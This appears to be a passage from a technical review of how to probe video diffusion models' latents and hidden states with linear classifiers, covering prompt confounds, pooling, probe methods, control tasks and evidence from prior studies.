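The source problem remains when all the videos are generated but come from several models. In *Seeking Physics in Diffusion Noise*, Tang, Zhong and Ding (2026) took videos from several generators, each video labelled by people for physical plausibility, then added noise and probed the hidden states of CogVideoX-2B. The representations clustered strongly by generator. Probes had a mean AUC of 0.611 when trained and tested on the same generator, but only 0.538, barely above chance, when tested on a different one. Tang and colleagues therefore trained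 their final classifier only on videos from the model they wanted to monitor.

### Controlling for the prompt

When one model generates all the videos, the main confound is the prompt. In an extreme example from Ghorbani's motion models, people "walking on a balance beam" float above the ground in nearly every sample because the model doesn't generate the beam. A probe could predict floating just by recognising the prompt. Similarly, a probe on the hidden states may detect the word "beheading" before there is any picture. Tang and colleagues discard the text tokens before averaging, but the video tokens still contain information picked up from the text through attention.

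The minimum is to group the split by prompt, so that all videos from a prompt, and ideally from its close paraphrases, go into either training or testing. The probe then can't score well on the test set by memorising prompts, but it can still learn that certain words usually lead to unsafe videos, and those words will appear in new prompts too.

Within-prompt scoring deals with this more directly. Ghorbani generated four motions per prompt in each run, subtracted each prompt's average from both the true values and the predictions, and correlated what was left. The subtraction removes anything the prompt adds equally to all its predictions. For a safe/unsafe label, the equivalent is to compute the AUC only from pairs of one safe and one unsafe video with the same prompt. If a prompt gives three unsafe videos and one safe one, the probe has three pairs to rank.

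A probe can be scored within a prompt only if that prompt's videos include both labels. If each video has a 50% chance of being unsafe, four videos will include both labels 88% of the time, but if the chance is 90%, this drops to 34%. It makes sense to run a small pilot to find prompts with mixed results, then generate more videos from those. The data from Kundu and colleagues do not allow this kind of scoring because they have one video per prompt. All the prompts came from the risky parts of the datasets, which at least avoids comparing violent requests with harmless ones.

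A monitor may use the prompt, so an ordinary AUC on new prompts is fine for evaluating one. Within-prompt scoring matters for the claim that the representation contains information about the video itself.

Matched pairs apply the same idea to existing videos. IntPhys, a set of simulated clips for testing intuitive physics, has possible and impossible versions of each scene, so background and objects can't predict the label. Ghorbani kept all four versions of a scene on the same side of the split. Esmati and colleagues describe a random 60/40 split but don't say whether they kept the versions together. For safety, the closest equivalent is two videos generated from the same prompt with different starting noise. Editing the prompt, for example from "hands over a knife" to "stabs with a knife", gives more control over the scene but brings back the prompt confound.

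### What pooling keeps and destroys

Unpooled hidden states for one Wan2.1-1.3B video, at every block, step and pass, take about 130 gigabytes at two bytes per number. Averaging them over all tokens reduces this to about 9 megabytes. In practice, researchers have to pool during generation and can't undo it, so saving more than one pooled version is worthwhile. The noisy latents from all 50 steps take only 90 megabytes, so they can be saved whole.

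| What the average keeps separate | Numbers in the latent | Numbers in the hidden states of one block |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (no pooling) | 898,560 | 21,565,440 |
| 9 latent frames and a 4 × 4 grid | 2,304 | 221,184 |
| 9 latent frames | 144 | 13,824 |
| Nothing (one average) | 16 | 1,536 |

A linear probe applied to the average of a video's token representations gives the same score as applying the probe to every token and averaging the results. It can therefore measure only how much of something a video contains. If a knife covers 140 of the 14,040 tokens and raises each of their scores by 1, the average rises by about 0.01. A slight change in lighting that raised every token's score by 0.01 would have the same effect.

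Kneifl and colleagues found that the best way to pool tokens depends on the quantity being probed. In Wan 2.1, probes predicted a projectile's launch angle with an R² of 0.61 from all tokens and 0.95 from only the tokens around the object. For the total momentum of two colliding balls, averaging over all tokens worked better, with an R² of 0.82 compared with 0.74. Some unsafe content, such as a small weapon, may occupy only part of the frame, as the projectile does, and some may fill it. Pooling only the relevant tokens requires knowing where they are, which the simulator provided for the balls. A safety study would need an object detector, and some harms, such as misinformation, have no particular location.

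Averages over all tokens are also sensitive to the background. When Kneifl and colleagues replaced a wooden floor with a checkerboard and readjusted only the scale and offset of their Wan probes, the median R² was 0.88 for the tokens around the ball and 0.21 for all tokens. A safety probe on an average over all tokens could fail in the same way if the violent scenes are set in dark alleys in the training videos and in kitchens in the test videos.

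Averaging helps by reducing noise. The mean of one latent channel covers 56,160 positions, which shrinks independent noise by a factor of about 237, to about 0.004 at t = 0.1. If the clean averages of two clips differ by 0.2, their noisy averages at that t differ by 0.02, five times the noise. Overall brightness or colour may therefore be readable very early, when individual objects are not. Averaging also makes position irrelevant, so a knife on the left and a knife on the right affect the same coordinates.

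Tang and colleagues average over space but keep the latent frames separate. This preserves the order of events, but for Wan the probe has nine times as many weights to fit as it would if the frames were averaged too. With a few hundred videos, a probe trained on a finer grid could easily score worse, even though the grid contains more information.

Averaging over denoising steps mixes noise levels and hides the step at which a signal appears. In Kundu and colleagues' paper, the main text describes an average over the first half of the steps, while the appendix describes a separate direction for each step, so anyone repeating the work has to choose between the two.

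More important for the comparison between sites, they pool the hidden states but not the latent. Both directions come from 500 videos, but the hidden-state direction uses 1,536 averages per video, while the latent direction uses all 898,560 numbers at each step. A knife changes different coordinates of the unpooled latent depending on where it appears, and 500 videos are far too few to learn them all. Kneifl and colleagues avoid this problem by pooling the latent in the same way as the activations. Otherwise, a difference between the sites could come from the pooling alone.

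## Fitting a linear probe and checking that its score means something

After pooling, each video is a vector z with a label y, and fitting a linear probe means choosing the weights w and the offset b. Several standard methods do this, and on the same data one can be 98% accurate while another barely beats chance. If a study reports that a linear direction failed, it therefore matters which method produced the direction.

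### Ways to choose the weights

**Logistic regression** turns the probe's score into a probability that the video is safe:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·z + b))

It then chooses w and b to minimise

(sum over videos of −log of the probability given to the true label) + (λ/2)·‖w‖²

The first term penalises confident mistakes, and the second keeps the weights small, with λ setting how strongly. There is no agreed value for λ. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) uses C = 1, and *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses λ = 10. C usually means 1/λ, so the second paper's penalty would be ten times as strong. Both papers first standardise the activations, rescaling every coordinate to mean 0 and variance 1. Without this step, the penalty most affects coordinates that vary little, because they need large weights to influence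 the probe's output.

**Ridge regression** codes safe as +1 and unsafe as −1 and minimises the squared error plus a similar penalty. If Z is the centred data matrix, with one row per video, the solution is

w = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹Zᵀy = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ + λI)⁻¹y

The second form is useful here because the matrix to invert has one row and one column per video. With 500 videos it is 500 × 500, even if z is the whole latent of 898,560 numbers. Ghorbani used this form to fit the ridge classifiers on Wan's clean latent.

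**Difference in means** needs no optimisation. The direction is w = μ₁ − μ₀, the average safe vector minus the average unsafe one. If the classes are equally common, the threshold goes halfway between the two averages. If every safe video has an unsafe partner from the same prompt, whatever the partners share cancels out of the difference. With unpaired videos, the direction also includes any average difference between the prompts that led to safe videos and those that led to unsafe ones.

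**Linear discriminant analysis** corrects the difference in means for how the representations vary within each class:

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here Σ is the within-class covariance matrix. The correction reduces the weight on coordinates that fluctuate for reasons unrelated to the label, but it requires estimating the D(D + 1)/2 separate entries of Σ, about 1.2 million for Wan's 1,536-dimensional hidden states. An estimate from 500 videos has no inverse. The usual fix is to add λI to the estimate, and varying λ gives the family of directions that Sadeghi and Becker tested.

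Ridge regression on two classes produces this family, up to the length of w and a rescaling of λ. As the penalty grows, the ridge direction approaches the difference in means. Tuning the ridge penalty over a wide enough range therefore also tests the difference in means, but testing only the difference in means leaves out the other ridge directions.

### Supervised PCA with two classes

Supervised PCA, the method Kundu and colleagues use, looks more sophisticated than any of these. It finds the unit vector u that maximises uᵀAu, where

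A = RᵀHYYᵀHR

Each row of R contains one video's averaged activations. Y has a "safe" column and an "unsafe" column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the other. H subtracts each column's mean. The solution is the eigenvector of A with the largest eigenvalue.

With two classes, the calculation reduces to the difference in means. Suppose n₁ of the N videos are safe and n₀ are unsafe. After centring, the "safe" column of the label matrix contains n₀/N for each safe video and −n₁/N for each unsafe one. Call this column c. The "unsafe" column is 1 minus the "safe" column, so centring turns it into −c. The centred label matrix is therefore [c, −c], which has rank one.

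Multiplying by the activations gives

Rᵀc = (n₀/N)·n₁μ₁ − (n₁/N)·n₀μ₀ = (n₁n₀/N)(μ₁ − μ₀)

and since c and −c contribute equally to A,

A = 2(n₁n₀/N)²(μ₁ − μ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ

A matrix of this form has a single nonzero eigenvalue. Its eigenvector is the difference-in-means direction, scaled to length 1, and the eigenvalue is

2(n₁n₀/N)²‖μ₁ − μ₀‖²

With binary labels, A has rank at most 1, a tighter bound than the 2 that Kundu and colleagues state.

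The score for how strongly each block encodes safety is the sum of the largest eigenvalues, which depends on the scale of the activations. If every activation doubles, the score quadruples, although the classes are no easier to separate. The score's rise with depth could therefore come partly from larger activations in later blocks. The score also depends on class balance. For 500 videos, the factor 2(n₁n₀/N)² is 31,250 with an even split but 423 if only 15 videos are safe, so scores from different models aren't comparable. Held-out AUC doesn't depend on scale, and its expected value doesn't depend on class balance.

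Given the derivation, it is also unclear which labels Kundu and colleagues used. In their appendix, they combine the top six components, and they report that the first captures about 68% of the safety-relevant variance. Binary labels give only one component, which captures 100% by construction. Six components require more label columns, such as the 13 or 7 category probabilities that their classifiers output. They write in the appendix that they recorded these probabilities, but then describe a single "safe" label for each video, which would again allow only one component.

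If they did use category labels, the first component could mostly separate one common kind of harm from everything else, rather than safe from unsafe. Adding up components also creates a problem because the sign of each one is arbitrary, so software may return u or −u. Kundu and colleagues describe fixing the sign of the final sum but not the signs of its components. The effect is probably limited, because if the first component has 68% of the total weight, the sum is at most about 25 degrees away from it, whatever the other signs are.

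### A case where the difference in means fails

Suppose a pooled latent has two channels, which vary independently within each class. One has a narrow range and tracks something closely tied to the label. The other has a wide range because it tracks overall brightness, which varies widely between videos.

| | Narrow channel | Wide channel |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between class means | 0.2 | 2 |
| Standard deviation within each class | 0.05 | 10 |
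| Gap in standard deviations | 4 | 0.2 |
| Weight from difference in means | 0.2 | 2 |
| Weight from the best linear rule | 80 | 0.02 |

The difference in means gives the wide channel ten times the weight of the narrow one because its gap is ten times larger. The average scores of the two classes differ by 0.2² + 2² = 4.04. Within each class, the standard deviation of the score is √((0.2 × 0.05)² + (2 × 10)²), or about 20, almost all of it from brightness, so the classes are only 0.2 standard deviations apart. If they are equally common and normally distributed, a threshold halfway between them is about 54% accurate.

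The best linear rule divides each gap by the channel's variance, giving weights of 0.2/0.05² = 80 and 2/10² = 0.02. With these weights, the classes are √(4² + 0.2²) ≈ 4.0 standard deviations apart and the rule is about 98% accurate. The label is almost perfectly linearly accessible, but anyone who tried only the difference in means, or supervised PCA with binary labels, would conclude that it wasn't.

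Standardising the channels first would fix this example, raising the difference-in-means score to about 97.5%. It doesn't help when the channels share a fluctuation that the probe has to cancel, as in the earlier example with h₁ = s + n and h₂ = n. Kundu and colleagues centre their data but do not mention standardising it, so a direction they found in the noisy latent could fail for this reason even if a good linear probe would succeed.

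The gap can be large in real models too. In the three language models that Sadeghi and Becker studied, the best directions for detecting truthfulness and sentiment had held-out AUCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in means. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), which probes language models on true and false statements, reports that difference-in-means probes are about as accurate as logistic regression. However, when the test data resemble the training data, it applies the covariance correction, which turns the method into linear discriminant analysis. How much worse the uncorrected difference in means performs depends on the representation, so comparing the latent with the hidden states requires a tuned probe for each.

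### More dimensions than videos

A flexible probe has the opposite problem, because it can separate the training videos even if the labels are meaningless. Thomas Cover worked out in 1965 how often this happens. Take N points in D dimensions, in general position (roughly, with no accidental alignments, such as three points on a line in a plane). There are 2^N ways to label them safe or unsafe, and the number that a linear boundary can reproduce perfectly is

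2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, D)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For four points in a plane this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. With the four points from the earlier toy example, the two that fail are the "same or differ" label and its reverse. Add a third dimension, with the points no longer all in one plane, and a linear boundary can reproduce all 16.

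When D is at least N − 1, the formula gives 2^N, the total number of ways to label N videos. A linear probe on 1,536 averaged activations can therefore fit any labelling of 500 videos, so a perfect score on the training videos is guaranteed whatever the labels mean. The same is true of the unpooled latent, but when the latent is averaged down to 16 numbers, a linear boundary can reproduce fewer than one in 10¹⁰⁰ of the possible labellings. Comparing training accuracy would favour the hidden states over this averaged latent even if both were pure noise.

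Sadeghi and Becker describe how, in this situation, their family of directions approaches the part of μ₁ − μ₀ that is perpendicular to all the variation within the training classes as λ shrinks to zero. The safe training videos then all get exactly the same score, and the unsafe ones all share a different score. This would look like a strong result on a plot, but random labels produce it as well.

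Even the difference in means can separate noise in the data it was fitted to. Suppose 500 vectors each contain 1,536 independent random numbers with a standard deviation of 1, and a random half of the vectors are labelled safe. By chance, the two class averages will be about √(1,536 × (1/250 + 1/250)) ≈ 3.5 apart. Plotted along the direction between these averages, the 500 vectors form two well-separated humps with an AUC of about 0.99, although new vectors would get 0.5. The effect is weaker in real hidden states, because their variation is concentrated in fewer directions. It is far stronger in the unpooled noisy latent at the first step, where the chance gap would be about 85 standard deviations. A plot of the training videos along a fitted direction is therefore not evidence that the representation encodes the label.

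Fitting a probe, choosing its settings and testing it each require separate videos. Ermellino and colleagues fitted a direction for each layer of their language models on 500 examples, chose the layer on another 100, and tested on the rest. If a block contains no signal, its probe's AUC on 100 examples split evenly between two classes has a standard deviation of about 0.06. The best of 30 such blocks could easily have an AUC of around 0.62 on the examples used to choose it, though the inflation would be smaller if neighbouring blocks give similar scores.

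### Checking a probe that succeeds

The simplest check is to shuffle the labels and repeat the whole fitting procedure, including the choice of block and penalty. Doing this many times shows what scores the procedure produces when there is no signal. When Ghorbani probed videos of possible and impossible events, a probe trained on the real labels picked the possible video from a pair 79.6% of the time. Over 1,000 shuffles, the average accuracy was 49.9% and 5% of shuffles exceeded 56.7%, so a result of 55% with the real labels could easily have been chance. Ghorbani shuffled labels only among versions of the same scene, so each scene still had two videos labeled possible and two labeled impossible. The equivalent for safety features is to shuffle labels only among videos from the same prompt.

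Shuffling labels across the whole dataset doesn't rule out confounds. A probe that detects which prompt or website a clip came from will easily outscore one trained on the shuffled labels.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a test for memorisation. Each word in the vocabulary is given a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can do well on this control task only by recognising individual words. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On the first layer of ELMo, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored about the same on the real task (97.3%) but 92.8% on the control task, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points.

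Ranking sites by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but less selective (26.0 points against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on word identity. Comparing hidden states with latents carries a similar risk, because the hidden states receive the prompt directly and may make prompts easier to recognise.

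For videos, the natural control task gives each prompt a random label that all its videos share. This task needs a different split from the main test, because a probe can't predict random labels for new prompts and will score near 50% however much it memorises. Both tasks should therefore be run again with, say, three of each prompt's four videos in training and the fourth in testing. A high control score then shows that the probe can recognise prompts.

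*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will work when inserted elsewhere. States from early positions work more often, so a probe could score well by learning position alone. One control gives each position a random label. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but no longer matches labels to individual states. The real probes' AUC exceeded the second control's by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another. A video version would shuffle safety labels among samples from the same prompt. If a safety probe does no better than this control, it has probably learned only which prompts are risky.

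Selectivity can warn of a problem with a probe, but it doesn't measure how much a representation encodes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unlike real ones. In real text "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is memorisation. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) goes too far when it treats high selectivity as showing that a representation encodes the property. A probe for nudity could be highly selective while detecting only a website's watermark.

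Baselines test some of these alternatives directly. The most important is a probe on the prompt's text vector, alongside one on the text vector and the representation combined. A second baseline is a probe on the noisy latent that entered the transformer, pooled in the same way as the hidden states. In Ghorbani's motion models, a probe on the noisy input predicted balance with an R² of 0.383, compared with 0.838 for the best layer, so the layers had made the information easier to read. A few brightness, colour and motion statistics make a good third baseline.

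It is also worth fitting the probe to a network with random weights. Hewitt and Liang put an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors, and a linear probe on its outputs reached 96.3% accuracy, almost as high as a probe on ELMo's trained second layer. If a probe on a randomly initialised video transformer did nearly as well as one on Wan, the probe's success would be little evidence of what Wan had learned.

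Testing an intervention with the probe that defined it can't show that the probe's direction has a causal effect. Ermellino and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this direction from unsafe examples and found that the same probe then labelled nearly all of them "safe". They present this as causal evidence, but subtracting α times the unit direction always lowers the probe's score by α‖w‖. With a large enough α, every example must change label, even if the probe was fitted to noise.

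### How uncertain the score is

Videos from the same prompt resemble one another, so they aren't independent samples. If m videos come from each prompt and the correlation between them is ρ, then n videos are equivalent to roughly n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With four videos per prompt and a correlation of 0.5, 400 test videos are equivalent to about 160 independent ones.

The bootstrap accounts for this without an estimate of ρ. It draws whole prompts at random with replacement, recomputes the AUC, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. A comparison of the latent with the hidden states should use the same draws for both, as Ghorbani did for competing readouts, because the difference between the two scores can often be estimated more precisely than either score alone. If the clips are cut from longer films, the bootstrap should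 draw whole films instead of prompts.

These intervals leave out the variation that comes from fitting the probe on different training data, so refitting it with a few other splits is worthwhile. Ghorbani's pilot study had only 12 test prompts. When Ghorbani reused its split on larger datasets, the gap between the two methods was −0.003, 0.022 or 0.049 depending on the random seed, too unstable to show which method was better.

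Chance AUCs vary more when one class is rare. For 500 independent videos, the standard deviation of a chance AUC is 0.026 if half are safe but 0.076 if only 15 videos are. With only 15 safe videos, an AUC of 0.62 is well within the range expected by chance.

### Checking a probe that fails

A score near 0.5 may mean that the label isn't linearly accessible, or that the test couldn't have detected it even if it were. One possible cause of the second problem is a penalty λ that doesn't suit the scale of the data. The average within-class variance per dimension was about 0.01 in one of the language models Sadeghi and Becker studied and 4,000 to 7,000 in another, so the same λ would be enormous for one and negligible for the other. They measured λ in units of this variance, and the best probes had λ close to one unit. The latent and the hidden states may also differ greatly in scale, so λ needs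 to be tuned separately for each.

Validation data for tuning a probe should come from prompts outside the training set. Ghorbani first chose ridge penalties by leaving out one frame at a time, which kept other frames of the same motion in the training data. Ghorbani later repeated the comparison with whole prompts held out. A stronger penalty can also limit memorisation. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, the right penalty on the weights made neural-network probes more selective, but dropout, which randomly switches off inputs or units during training, did not reliably do so.

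A learning curve shows whether more videos would improve a probe. When Ghorbani's linear probe on 512 activations was used to predict balance, its R² rose from 0.553 with 13 training prompts to 0.744 with 52, 0.798 with 100 and about 0.838 with roughly 200. If a latent probe is still improving at 500 videos, a low score at that point doesn't yet show that it has failed.

The most informative check is to add a signal of known size and see whether the procedure detects it. Ghorbani used this to test the finding that, for balance and flight, a layer adds nothing to the motion model's own estimate. The signal was the part of the label that the estimate did not predict, with enough noise added that its best linear use would raise R² by only 0.005, 0.01 or 0.02. Ghorbani added this signal to the layer's activations along a random direction and reran the whole analysis.

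| Signal added to the layer | Balance: gain in R² | Flight: gain in overall AUC | Flight: gain within prompt and frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (real layer) | 0.000 | −0.004 | −0.008 |
| 0.005 | 0.013 | −0.010 | 0.018 |
| 0.01 | 0.025 | 0.001 | 0.042 |
| 0.02 | 0.040 | 0.001 | 0.072 |

For balance, the analysis detected even the smallest planted signal, so the zero gain from the real layer is convincing. The measured gains exceed the planted amounts because the tuned readouts could also use the signal nonlinearly. For flight, the overall AUC was already near 0.97 and showed no detectable gain even from the largest planted signal, but the score within each prompt and frame did. Without planting signals, Ghorbani might have relied on the overall AUC, which could not show a gain.

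The same idea would make a negative result in the video latent much stronger. For each video, an experimenter can calculate s = d·y + ε, where y is 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe and ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 1, and add s, suitably scaled, to the latent along a random direction. Recovering s perfectly would give an AUC of only Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, so d = 0.74 plants a signal with a maximum AUC of 0.70.

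Adding the signal after pooling tests only the fitting, while adding it to a small patch of the full latent also tests whether pooling destroys it. The patch's position should vary between videos, as a weapon's would. If the probe finds a signal strong enough for a score of 0.70 when it is spread over the whole frame, but misses the same signal in a patch, a null result rules out only signals of that strength that are spread over the whole frame.

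### An ordered procedure

1. Write down the site, the denoising step, the pooling and the label, along with the smallest AUC worth detecting, such as 0.60.
2. Generate at least four videos for each of about 500 prompts. Put 300 prompts in training, 100 in validation and 100 in testing, and keep close paraphrases together. If either class is rare, generate more.
3. Standardise every coordinate using the means and standard deviations of the training videos only.
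4. At each site, fit ridge or logistic regression with penalties from very weak to very strong, and choose the penalty and block on the validation prompts. Save the difference in means as well, since it is a candidate for steering.
5. Fit the baselines with the same care: the prompt's text vector, the noisy latent, simple image statistics and a transformer with random weights. Then fit the text vector together with each representation.
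6. Plant signals of several sizes at each site, before pooling, and find the smallest one that the validation score detects. If it is larger than the AUC from step 1, collect more videos or change the pooling.
7. Refit on a quarter and a half of the training prompts. If the score is still rising at the full size, generate more videos before comparing sites.
8. Run the control task with random labels for each prompt, using the split that puts videos from every prompt in both training and testing.
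9. Score the test prompts once. Report the AUC overall and within prompts, with bootstrap intervals over prompts, for each site and for the difference between sites.
10. Repeat steps 4 and 9 with shuffled labels, 1,000 times if possible, and compare the real scores with the results.

The label is linearly accessible at a site if the probe scores higher than it does with shuffled labels and adds predictive information beyond the text vector on new prompts. If it doesn't, the result rules out only linear signals large enough for the planted-signal test to detect, and only with that pooling.

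## What probes find in the latent itself

The direct test of Kundu and colleagues' claim would be to fit a linear probe for safety to a video model's latent and score it on held-out videos. They based their argument against the noisy latent on steering instead, and none of the other video studies described below ran this test either. The existing evidence is indirect. Khatri and Prabhu detect one kind of unsafe content in the clean latent, but with nonlinear classifiers. Three other groups fit linear readouts to latents, but to predict physical properties of the video instead of safety.

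### Adult content in the clean latent

Khatri and Prabhu trained two classifiers to recognise adult content in clean latents from the 5-billion-parameter version of CogVideoX. The larger one, with 11.3 million parameters, runs convolutions (small filters that slide across space and time) over the latent, averages the result within each frame, compares the frames with a six-layer transformer and then averages over time. Its F1 score on the test clips was 97.29%, with a precision of 98.63% and a recall of 95.99%. The smaller one, a plain convolutional network with 324,000 parameters, had an F1 score of 83.87%.

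A classifier that labelled every test clip "adult" would get an F1 score of 70% or 63%, depending on which of the two printed class counts belongs to the adult clips. Both networks beat that, so the latent contains information about the label, though a classifier could partly be recognising which website a clip came from.

Showing that the latent contains information about adult content is a weak finding, because the decoder turns the same latent into a video in which anyone can see that content. Khatri and Prabhu conclude that the latents "encode rich semantic information", but classifiers this flexible might do as well on raw pixels. The paper gives no linear baseline, so its results don't show how much easier the latent makes it to detect the content. Averaging each of the 16 channels over the clip and fitting a logistic regression to the 8,830 training clips would have provided a baseline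 with little compute.

The 13-point gap between the two networks is also hard to interpret. Khatri and Prabhu attribute the larger network's lead to preserved spatial structure, but both networks apply spatial convolutions and then average over space. The networks also differ in size by a factor of 35 and in how they handle time.

It is also unclear how much of each clip the classifiers were given. Khatri and Prabhu say all the stored latents take up about 1.2 gigabytes, which is about 109 kilobytes for each of the 11,039 clips. But a single latent frame of 16 × 60 × 90 numbers takes 173 kilobytes at two bytes per number. Either the 1.2-gigabyte figure is wrong or the classifiers used far less than the full latent of a ten-second clip.

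### Linear probes for physical plausibility

The most careful linear tests measure whether a probe can distinguish physically possible events from impossible ones. This is only a proxy for safety, and it probably underestimates how well probes would detect unsafe content. IntPhys uses matched scenes so that general appearance doesn't reveal the label, whereas unsafe videos often look different from safe ones because they contain blood, bare skin or fire. A linear probe that can't detect that a ball has vanished might still detect some of these differences. Plausibility is a closer proxy for harms that depend on how an event unfolds, such as whether one person hits another or helps them up.

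Esmati and colleagues fitted linear probes to clean latents from the autoencoders of Wan, LTX-Video and CogVideoX. Accuracy was at chance (50%) in every category of IntPhys and InfLevel, two benchmarks of possible and impossible events. It was also at chance in all four categories of IntPhys 2, a harder version of IntPhys with photorealistic scenes and moving cameras.

They back this up with a t-SNE plot of the latents, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions while trying to keep neighbours together. Possible and impossible videos are thoroughly mixed in the plot. This adds little evidence, because t-SNE also doesn't cleanly separate the classes in the hidden states, where linear probes succeed.

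The public code from Esmati and colleagues leaves out the latent baseline, so Ghorbani rebuilt it for Wan 2.1 by averaging the latent over time and space, then tried readouts that keep more detail. Ghorbani used the 360 IntPhys development videos, which cover 90 scenes with two physically possible and two impossible versions each. A video of 97 frames at 256 × 256 pixels has a latent with 16 channels, 25 frames and 32 × 32 positions, or 409,600 numbers.

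Per-video accuracy measures how often a readout correctly judges a single clip as possible or impossible. Pairwise accuracy measures how often it identifies the possible clip in a pair from the same scene. Chance is 50% for both.

| What the classifier reads | Numbers per video | Per-video accuracy | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over time and space | 16 | 50.1% | 52.1% |
| Average of each latent frame | 400 | 51.5% | 50.4% |
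| Averages on a 4 × 4 grid in each frame | 6,400 | 50.9% | 54.4% |
| Grid averages and their signed changes between frames | 12,544 | 52.8% | 52.2% |
| Frame averages and their absolute changes | 784 | 53.4% | 57.4% |
| Absolute changes of the grid averages | 6,144 | 61.8% | 77.9% |
| Grid averages and their absolute changes | 12,544 | 62.1% | 79.6% |
| Small neural network on grid averages and changes | about 12,500 | 50.4% | 53.9% |

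The first four readouts are linear in the latent, since a signed change is one frame minus the previous one, and all four stay close to chance. Ghorbani therefore confirms the narrow result for Wan, that none of these linear readouts detects plausibility in the clean latent. But taking absolute values before the linear classifier raises pairwise accuracy to nearly 80%, so the latent does contain information about plausibility.

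The absolute value's advantage doesn't seem to come from trying many transforms and keeping the best. Ghorbani tried ten readouts, and the absolute value was the only fixed nonlinearity among them. The two readouts that used absolute changes on the grid were also the best in each of the benchmark's three parts, with pairwise accuracies between 78.5% and 82.0%. No other readout exceeded 64.8% in any part.

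The per-video scores are much lower, though. Suppose a classifier's output measures sudden change. It gives a scene with a fast ball 10 when the motion is possible and 12 when it is impossible, and a scene with a slow ball 3 and 5. The impossible version gets the higher number in both pairs, but any single threshold misclassifies at least one of the four videos. A safety monitor has to classify each video without a matching harmless version to compare it with, so 62% better indicates how well this readout could work in practice.

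### Why absolute changes work and the neural network doesn't

A simplified scene shows what the absolute value adds. Suppose we record whether a ball is in a grid cell (1) or not (0) before and after some moment. In the two possible videos, the ball is there throughout (1, 1) or never there (0, 0). In the two impossible ones, it vanishes (1, 0) or appears from nowhere (0, 1).

This is the earlier "same or differ" example in another form, so no weighted sum of the two values can tell the classes apart. Signed changes don't help because vanishing gives −1 and appearing gives +1, which cancel, whereas the absolute change is 1 in both cases.

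The grid matters because the event is small. Each cell of Ghorbani's grid covers 64 of the frame's 1,024 latent positions. If a ball fills 32 positions in one cell, its disappearance changes that cell's average by half of the ball's contrast with the background. It changes the whole-frame average by only a thirty-second of that contrast, which ordinary movement elsewhere can easily hide. This fits the drop from 77.9% to 57.4% when the absolute changes come from whole-frame averages.

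Large changes alone don't identify the impossible videos. When Ghorbani scored each video by its largest change in any cell, with no training, pairwise accuracy was 50.0%, the same as chance. The average change between frames was also nearly the same in both classes, at most 1.03 times as large in the impossible videos. Ordinary motion, such as a ball rolling into a cell, also changes that cell, so the classifier has to learn which changes matter, with a separate weight for every cell, channel and moment. Some of those weights may reflect where and when events tend to happen in IntPhys. If so, the readout would transfer poorly to other footage.

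In principle, the small neural network could have discovered the same transform. It uses ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, and two of them make an absolute value:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Ghorbani reports only that the network failed to train on a dataset of about 290 videos. There are several likely reasons. Each frame supplies 256 grid averages and about as many changes, so the first layer alone has roughly 98,000 weights. No weighted sum of the inputs predicts the label, so training can't start from a partly successful linear rule and improve it. The network also compresses each frame into 64 features and pools them over time, which discards some of the spatial and temporal detail that the successful readout keeps.

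When data are scarce, a flexible probe's failure to find a feature is therefore only weak evidence that the feature is absent. Khatri and Prabhu trained their smaller network on about 30 times as many clips, probably with an easier label. For a safety study with a few hundred videos, it makes sense to also try fitting a linear probe after a few fixed transforms, such as absolute changes or squared values within each grid cell.

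### Properties that linear probes do find

Some properties are linearly accessible in the latent. As a baseline for their hidden-state probes, Kneifl and colleagues also probed the transformer's input, which in their models consists of the noisy latent and the clean latent of the first frame.

Subtracting the gaps they report from their hidden-state scores gives the baseline's R². These are the results for Wan 2.1 when signal and noise have equal weight:

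| Property | Average over the whole frame | Average around the moving ball |
|---|---|---|
| Radius of a rolling ball | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Total mass of two colliding balls | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Speed of a rolling ball | 0.25 | 0.84 |
| Launch angle of a thrown ball | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| Strength of gravity | 0.06 | 0.27 |
| Angle at which two balls approach each other | −0.01 | −0.05 |

A bigger ball covers more of the frame, so it shifts the whole-frame average in proportion to its area, and a linear probe can use that shift. The same explanation works for mass, which depends on size in these simulations. The region around the ball hides this information because Kneifl and colleagues scale the region to the ball's size, so the ball always fills about the same share of it. Size is also visible in the clean first frame, so the 0.94 doesn't show that a noisy latent would be enough by itself.

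Speed shows the opposite pattern. The autoencoder merges four video frames into one latent frame, so each latent frame contains some local trace of movement. A probe finds that trace around the ball, but averaging over the whole frame dilutes it with the rest of the scene.

Estimating gravity requires measuring how the speed changes over a longer stretch of video. Removing the noise doesn't help much. Probes on a single clean latent frame predicted gravity with an R² of only 0.07 to 0.12, even around the ball. The results for size, speed and gravity are much the same in the other two models in the study, CogVideoX-1.5 and Open-Sora 2.0.

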